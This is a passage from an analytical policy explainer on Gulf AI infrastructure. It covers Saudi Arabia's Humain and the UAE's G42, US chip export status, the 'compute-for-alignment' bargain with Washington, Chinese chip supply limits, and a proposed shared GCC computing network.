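By September 2026 the Emirates had an export status called A:5, which let G42 buy advanced chips without a license until 2027, but Saudi Arabia did not. Soliman told Hancock that bringing in outside investors was how Humain pays for construction and "gets ready for a G42-style arrangement with Washington". The Aramco deal did little to prepare Humain for such an arrangement, since it left the company wholly owned by two companies that the Saudi state controls. A New York listing or a large American shareholder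 would fit his explanation better.

### What does "compute-for-alignment" mean?

Soliman calls the new relationship "compute-for-alignment". Alignment here means siding with American technology, not making AI systems follow human values. The United States lets the Gulf states have advanced chips, and they build on American hardware, cloud services and security rules instead of Chinese ones. In the primer, he contrasts this with "compute-for-security", in which Washington would also commit to defending the data centers.

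The bargain gives Washington continuing influence, because Humain will need new chips every few years as well as software and technical support. But it doesn't guarantee loyalty. Soliman writes that the Gulf states could still pursue AI through Beijing, though that route would be longer and more complex. Saudi Arabia has also kept some Chinese suppliers. Huawei opened a cloud data center in Riyadh in 2023, and Lenovo is a partner in a Saudi factory project. The bargain therefore secures only a preference for American technology, which could weaken as Chinese chips improve.

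### Should American AI go to the Gulf?

Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argued against the idea in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, published by Foreign Policy in May 2025. They said that chips are scarce, so American companies can't use the ones sent to the Gulf. They also argued that closer allies have energy to offer and that AI is harder to secure abroad.

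Researchers had already described the security problem to Transformer in late 2024. Yusuf Mahmood of the research institute RAND expected that companies with data centers abroad would find it much harder to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Konstantin Pilz of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, said that Gulf states could smuggle chips to China, rent computing to Chinese users or train models for them. He also said that the United States has less say over whether computers are used responsibly when they are in another country.

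Soliman replied in July 2025 with *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh*, also for Foreign Policy. He warned that if Washington turned the Gulf away out of suspicion, or because its governments are not democratic, China would be "quick to fill" the gap. In December, he answered Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy directly. He wanted the United States to build data centers at home, in allied countries such as Canada and Norway, and in the Gulf at the same time, and then link them. He argued that America's allies would remain allies wherever the data centers went, but that American influence in the Gulf could fade.

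His reply to the concern about scarcity is weaker than it could be. He concedes that the Gulf's chips could come at Europe's expense but argues that the Gulf has taken on a role Europe failed to fill, which doesn't answer the concern about American companies. A better answer is that chips are useless without power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked enough sites with power. A chip waiting for electricity in Virginia might be more useful in Riyadh. American companies can also use chips in Saudi Arabia as tenants, as Humain's unnamed customer plans to do. And 35,000 chips is a small number compared with the millions Nvidia sells each year, although 600,000 would be a more serious diversion.

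The security objection is harder for him to answer. His December reply doesn't address stolen models or smuggled chips, and an American tenant would still be operating under Saudi jurisdiction. The inspections and end-user checks implied by his May proposal would reduce the risk, so Washington has a reason to insist on them before it approves much larger shipments.

### Could China supply the chips instead?

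Soliman's warning about China depends on whether it could replace American suppliers. In December he wrote that China could not yet make and export advanced chips in the numbers needed for gigawatts of computing, though it might close the gap in a few years.

Production figures support his doubt. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US export official, estimated in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Huawei's large AI system draws about 560 kW for 384 chips, or 1.5 kW each, so the entire output would have used only 0.3 GW. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chips in 2026. Those would use 0.9 GW, less than half of Humain's original target, and Chinese customers would want most of them. Each chip also has much less computing power than one of Nvidia's best.

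China could still supply smaller data centers. Soliman notes that Huawei is targeting price-conscious buyers in the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and that a few tens of megawatts would be enough to run AI services for many businesses and government offices. But Saudi Arabia has no substitute today for American chips at the gigawatt scale Humain wants. Soliman sees this as a "critical window" for the United States to tie the Gulf to its technology. Washington also has the most power during this window to demand the binding controls he proposed in May 2025.

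## How does he compare Saudi Arabia with the United Arab Emirates?

Soliman treats Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as the two leaders of Gulf AI, with the Emirates ahead on experience and Saudi Arabia on size. His most detailed comparison, from October 2024, is between Google's agreement with PIF and Microsoft's agreement with G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company.

### Google in Dammam, Microsoft in Abu Dhabi

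Soliman presents Google's hub near Dammam as the simpler deal. Google expands a data center it already runs in the kingdom, sells the same AI services it sells elsewhere and probably keeps full operational control. It doesn't give PIF model weights or develop AI with the fund. He thinks the Microsoft deal goes further because it "may involve co-developing new AI capabilities" and includes Nvidia's H100 chips and a private network.

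The companies' announcements only partly support Soliman. PIF described joint research with Google on Arabic language models and Saudi applications, and said the two would explore using Arabic data to improve Gemini, Google's family of models. That is a modest form of joint development. Soliman also calls the H100 "proprietary technology", but Nvidia sold that chip to cloud companies around the world. The Dammam hub will use tensor processing units, which Google designs for itself, so "proprietary" fits the Saudi deal at least as well.

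Microsoft (2024) said it would "co-innovate" with G42, but its announcement mentions no model weights, H100 chips or private network. The only language model it describes sharing is G42's Arabic model, Jais, which joined Microsoft's catalog. Still, Soliman's use of "may" was reasonable, because Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that a later phase could include exporting chips and model weights.

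Soliman's comparison leaves out ownership, which has since become the more important difference. Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, the Emirates' main AI company. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, giving Microsoft a say in how the company is run. G42 agreed to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies signed an assurance agreement after consulting closely with the US and Emirati governments. Google gained a bigger data center but took no stake in a Saudi company.

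The Google deal has grown since Soliman described it as a data center that PIF would fund. In May 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced a $10 billion joint investment with PIF. The partners said they would launch the hub with Humain but didn't explain what Humain would own or operate.

### Who is ahead?

In December 2025, Soliman wrote that the Emirates "started early", with rules for AI, a dense network of data centers and deep partnerships. Saudi Arabia had "the scale and capital" but was still building the institutions it needed to carry out its plans quickly. The timelines in Soliman's primer, with Stargate UAE added from his list of next steps, show how large the head start was:

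| | Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Government body for AI | AI ministry, 2017 | SDAIA, 2019 |
| State-backed AI company | G42, 2018 | Humain, 2025 |
| AI investment | MGX, 2024 | PIF, through Humain and other companies |
| Large American-backed project | Stargate UAE, 2025 | Google-PIF hub, 2024 |

The two governments set up their AI bodies two years apart, but G42 had seven years to hire staff and find partners before Humain existed. The primer makes the countries look closer on language models than they were. It lists Falcon Arabic for the Emirates in 2025 and places ALLaM after Humain's launch the same year. In April 2024, three months before SDAIA's team published its paper on ALLaM, Jais was already due to be added to Microsoft's catalog.

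There is good evidence that the Emirates lead on rules. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026) describes Abu Dhabi's export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, as the only such system in the Gulf. Washington cited Emirati trade controls in July 2026 when it gave the UAE the favorable export status that Saudi Arabia lacks.

Saudi Arabia's advantage in capital is less clear. Its economy is more than twice as large as the UAE's, at $1.27 trillion against $569 billion according to the primer. But Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds together manage more money than PIF, which is now asking its companies to rely on it less. Mubadala, a state fund, also created MGX with G42 to invest in AI. Soliman calls MGX a "$100 billion" firm, though that was a target for the assets it would manage. Saudi Arabia's clearer advantages are its land, its population and the size of its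 electricity system.

The indicators Soliman cites don't separate the two countries by much:

- **Data centers:** He counts 36 in Saudi Arabia and 34 in the Emirates. Alvarez & Marsal's figures, which Hancock reports, show a wider gap in capacity per person: 12 watts in Saudi Arabia and around 50 in the Emirates. With about 11 million people, the Emirates would have roughly 550 MW, not far above the Saudi total of 467 MW. The Emirates therefore lead clearly on density but only slightly on total capacity.
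- **Government readiness:** Saudi Arabia's rise from 22nd to 15th in the Oxford Insights index took it past the Emirates, which fell from 13th to 19th. The change of method makes the reversal hard to interpret, especially as Oman dropped from 45th to 61st in the same edition.
- **Industry maturity:** Boston Consulting Group used more than 30 indicators, including skills, policy and investment, to sort countries into four categories. In April 2025 it put both countries in the second-highest, "AI Contenders".

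These figures don't include the number of advanced AI chips running in each country, which would be the best test of a plan to sell computing power.

### Is Saudi Arabia's bet on data centers unusual?

In June 2025 Soliman wrote that "unlike other national programs", Saudi Arabia was betting on more than models and software. It was also investing heavily in energy, data centers, semiconductors and connections.

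That was a poor description of the Emirates even then. Three weeks earlier, the presidents of the United States and the Emirates had unveiled a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States, with G42 leading construction of the first 1 GW. The full campus would have more than two and a half times the capacity Humain then planned for 2030. By May 2026, Soliman's leading example of Gulf construction was Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster on the campus involving OpenAI, Nvidia, Cisco and Oracle.

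The Emirates also appear to be building faster. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE should start operating in 2026, about five times the roughly 40 MW from Humain's first AMD cluster and first Nvidia delivery. The Emirates had negotiated for far more chips, too. Hussain describes a preliminary agreement for about 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, while Humain's largest plan with Nvidia was for up to 600,000 over three years, some of them in the United States.

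Saudi Arabia's size may give it an advantage later. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the Emirati campus, at full capacity, could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand. Saudi Arabia generates more than twice as much electricity as the Emirates, so Humain's 6.6 GW goal for 2034 would take roughly a seventh of current Saudi output. This comparison is the best support for Soliman's view that the kingdom has an advantage in scale, though it still has to build the data centers.

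The war has made the two countries' building programs more alike. Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that Iran had named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target and that Emirati officials now favor smaller, hardened sites. Humain's projects are also spread out, in Dammam on the Gulf coast, in Riyadh and on the Red Sea.

### Two sellers and their American partners

The next steps Soliman expects would put the two countries in competition for customers in Africa and Asia. He expects Saudi Arabia to expand Humain's data centers to gigawatt size, develop dozens of chip design firms and serve emerging markets. He thinks the Emirates will expand Stargate, invest across Europe, Africa and Asia, and export computing power.

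The two countries differ in how they look for customers. The Emirates are investing in infrastructure abroad, while Humain uses its investments to bring business to the kingdom. Soliman told Hancock that Humain's approach was "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". The approach could fill Saudi data centers sooner, but a start-up that accepts the money may end up with a supplier it wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

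The Emirates' better access to chips comes with a condition. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in the Federal Register, requires two Emirati AI companies with license-free access to advanced chips to become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep that access. The law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* identifies the companies as G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Hancock cites a Bloomberg report that G42 had held early talks with American companies about selling a majority stake.

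Soliman told her that the companies would keep their access through outside capital and "a possible American majority." This differs greatly from the "sovereign AI champion" he described in 2025. If Humain is preparing for a similar arrangement, as he says, Riyadh may have to choose between owning its AI company and getting chips for it quickly. Microsoft's stake in G42 was an early step toward American ownership, while Google's deal with PIF included no comparable stake.

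### What is "competitive convergence"?

Soliman sees the rivalry as useful. In the December report, he writes that competition over trade, technology and global standing has produced "a kind of competitive convergence in which each state's ambition accelerates the others". If Abu Dhabi announces a huge campus, Riyadh has a reason to build faster, and Doha and Kuwait have a reason to join in.

The timing is consistent with rivalry. Humain's launch and the Abu Dhabi campus came within three days of each other in May 2025, and Qatar set up its own national AI company, Qai, that December. But President Trump visited all three countries that May, and each government wanted a deal to announce, so his visit may explain the timing equally well.

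*The Gulf sovereignty paradox* is more pessimistic about this competition. It argues that by building separately, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are "fragmenting regional leverage against technology providers", when they could coordinate their purchases as they have sometimes coordinated oil policy through OPEC. The argument makes more sense for Riyadh than for Abu Dhabi, which would have gained little by waiting for its neighbor. In November 2025 Washington gave Humain and G42 the same chip allowance, but eight months later it gave only the Emirates better export status.

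Rivalry can therefore speed up construction without bringing the countries any closer to sharing what they build. Soliman needs both for his larger proposal.

### Build first, join up later

The December report proposes an AI stack for the whole GCC. Each state would first build its own computing capacity, without waiting for all six governments to agree, and the states would then connect their systems. Soliman wants to avoid what happened in the European Union, where national projects duplicated one another. He expects coordination to be easier in the GCC because it has six members instead of 27 and its sovereign funds can commit money without long parliamentary processes.

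His plan has three main parts that the states would share. The electricity grid that links the six GCC states would carry power for AI. A computing network would pool capacity from public and private data centers, modeled on a national network that China has been building since 2024. A GCC investment fund would pay for projects that benefit the whole region. He also wants the states to align their laws on moving data across borders.

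The grid link's 1.2 GW is less than a quarter of what the Abu Dhabi campus alone would need. Soliman mentions planned connections to Iraq, Egypt and Oman, but the first two would add little capacity between Riyadh and Abu Dhabi. Moving the computing would often be easier. If Saudi Arabia had spare power, an operator could send work there over fiber-optic cables instead of building new transmission lines.

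Soliman suggests that the states train an Arabic and English model together on chips in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. Riyadh and Abu Dhabi are about 800 km apart, so a signal takes at least 8 milliseconds to go there and back, thousands of times longer than between neighboring chips. Engineers can have the sites exchange data less often, but training in one place would still be simpler. The political case for a joint model is also weak because both countries already have their own Arabic models.

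The order of the plan undermines one of its main benefits, which is saving money. Soliman asks whether it would be easier for the states to build a third as many data centers each and share them. Sharing saves money only if the states agree before they build, and by the time national programs are ready to join up, each government will have paid for its own data centers. Sharing would still provide backup, which the Iranian strikes made much more valuable. A Saudi ministry could keep running on Emirati computers after an attack if Saudi law let its data leave the country and American chip rules allowed the arrangement.

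His model for the fund is the AI Infrastructure Partnership, which MGX, Microsoft and the American investment firms BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners created. Kuwait's sovereign fund has joined, and he would like PIF to join too. But Hussain notes that most of the partnership's infrastructure investment is meant for the United States. The partnership shows that Gulf funds will invest alongside each other, which is easier than agreeing on which country gets the next data center.

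### Can Riyadh and Abu Dhabi work together?

Soliman acknowledges that critics say the Gulf states are too divided for a common system, but he replies that the region is changing. Gulf states began to consider joint air defenses after Israel struck Doha in September 2025, and he argues that governments willing to cooperate on security could also coordinate computing.

Defense talks are weak evidence for this, because a common threat can bring governments together while they compete for the same customers. In May 2026, after Iran had fired thousands of missiles and drones at the region, Soliman still described a collective Gulf security framework as something for the states to create.

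Relations between the two countries also worsened almost as soon as the December report appeared. Late that month, Saudi aircraft bombed the Yemeni port of Mukalla, hitting what Riyadh said were weapons sent from the Emirates to southern separatists. The Emirates then withdrew their remaining forces from Yemen. In July 2026, officials from both countries posted messages of unity after months of friction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi Arabia, UAE officials signal unity after months of Gulf rift*. On September 29, the Emirati vice president, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, met the Saudi crown prince in Saudi Arabia. The Straits Times' *UAE vice president visits Saudi Arabia in first visit since rift* (2026) describes the trip as the first by a senior Emirati official since the quarrel began.

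The reconciliation makes cooperation possible again, but a shared computing network would need to survive the next dispute. Qatar offers a hopeful precedent, since it kept sending gas to the Emirates by pipeline while the Emirates and Saudi Arabia boycotted it from 2017 to 2021. But the gas was hard to replace, whereas each government is building its own computing capacity so that it won't have to depend on a neighbor.

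Cooperation through American companies may be more practical. The Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration* suggests that Saudi Arabia and Israel could cooperate on AI infrastructure this way, without diplomatic relations. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates could do so more easily. A cloud company with data centers in both countries could move customers' work between them under its existing contracts, and the two governments would only have to permit it.
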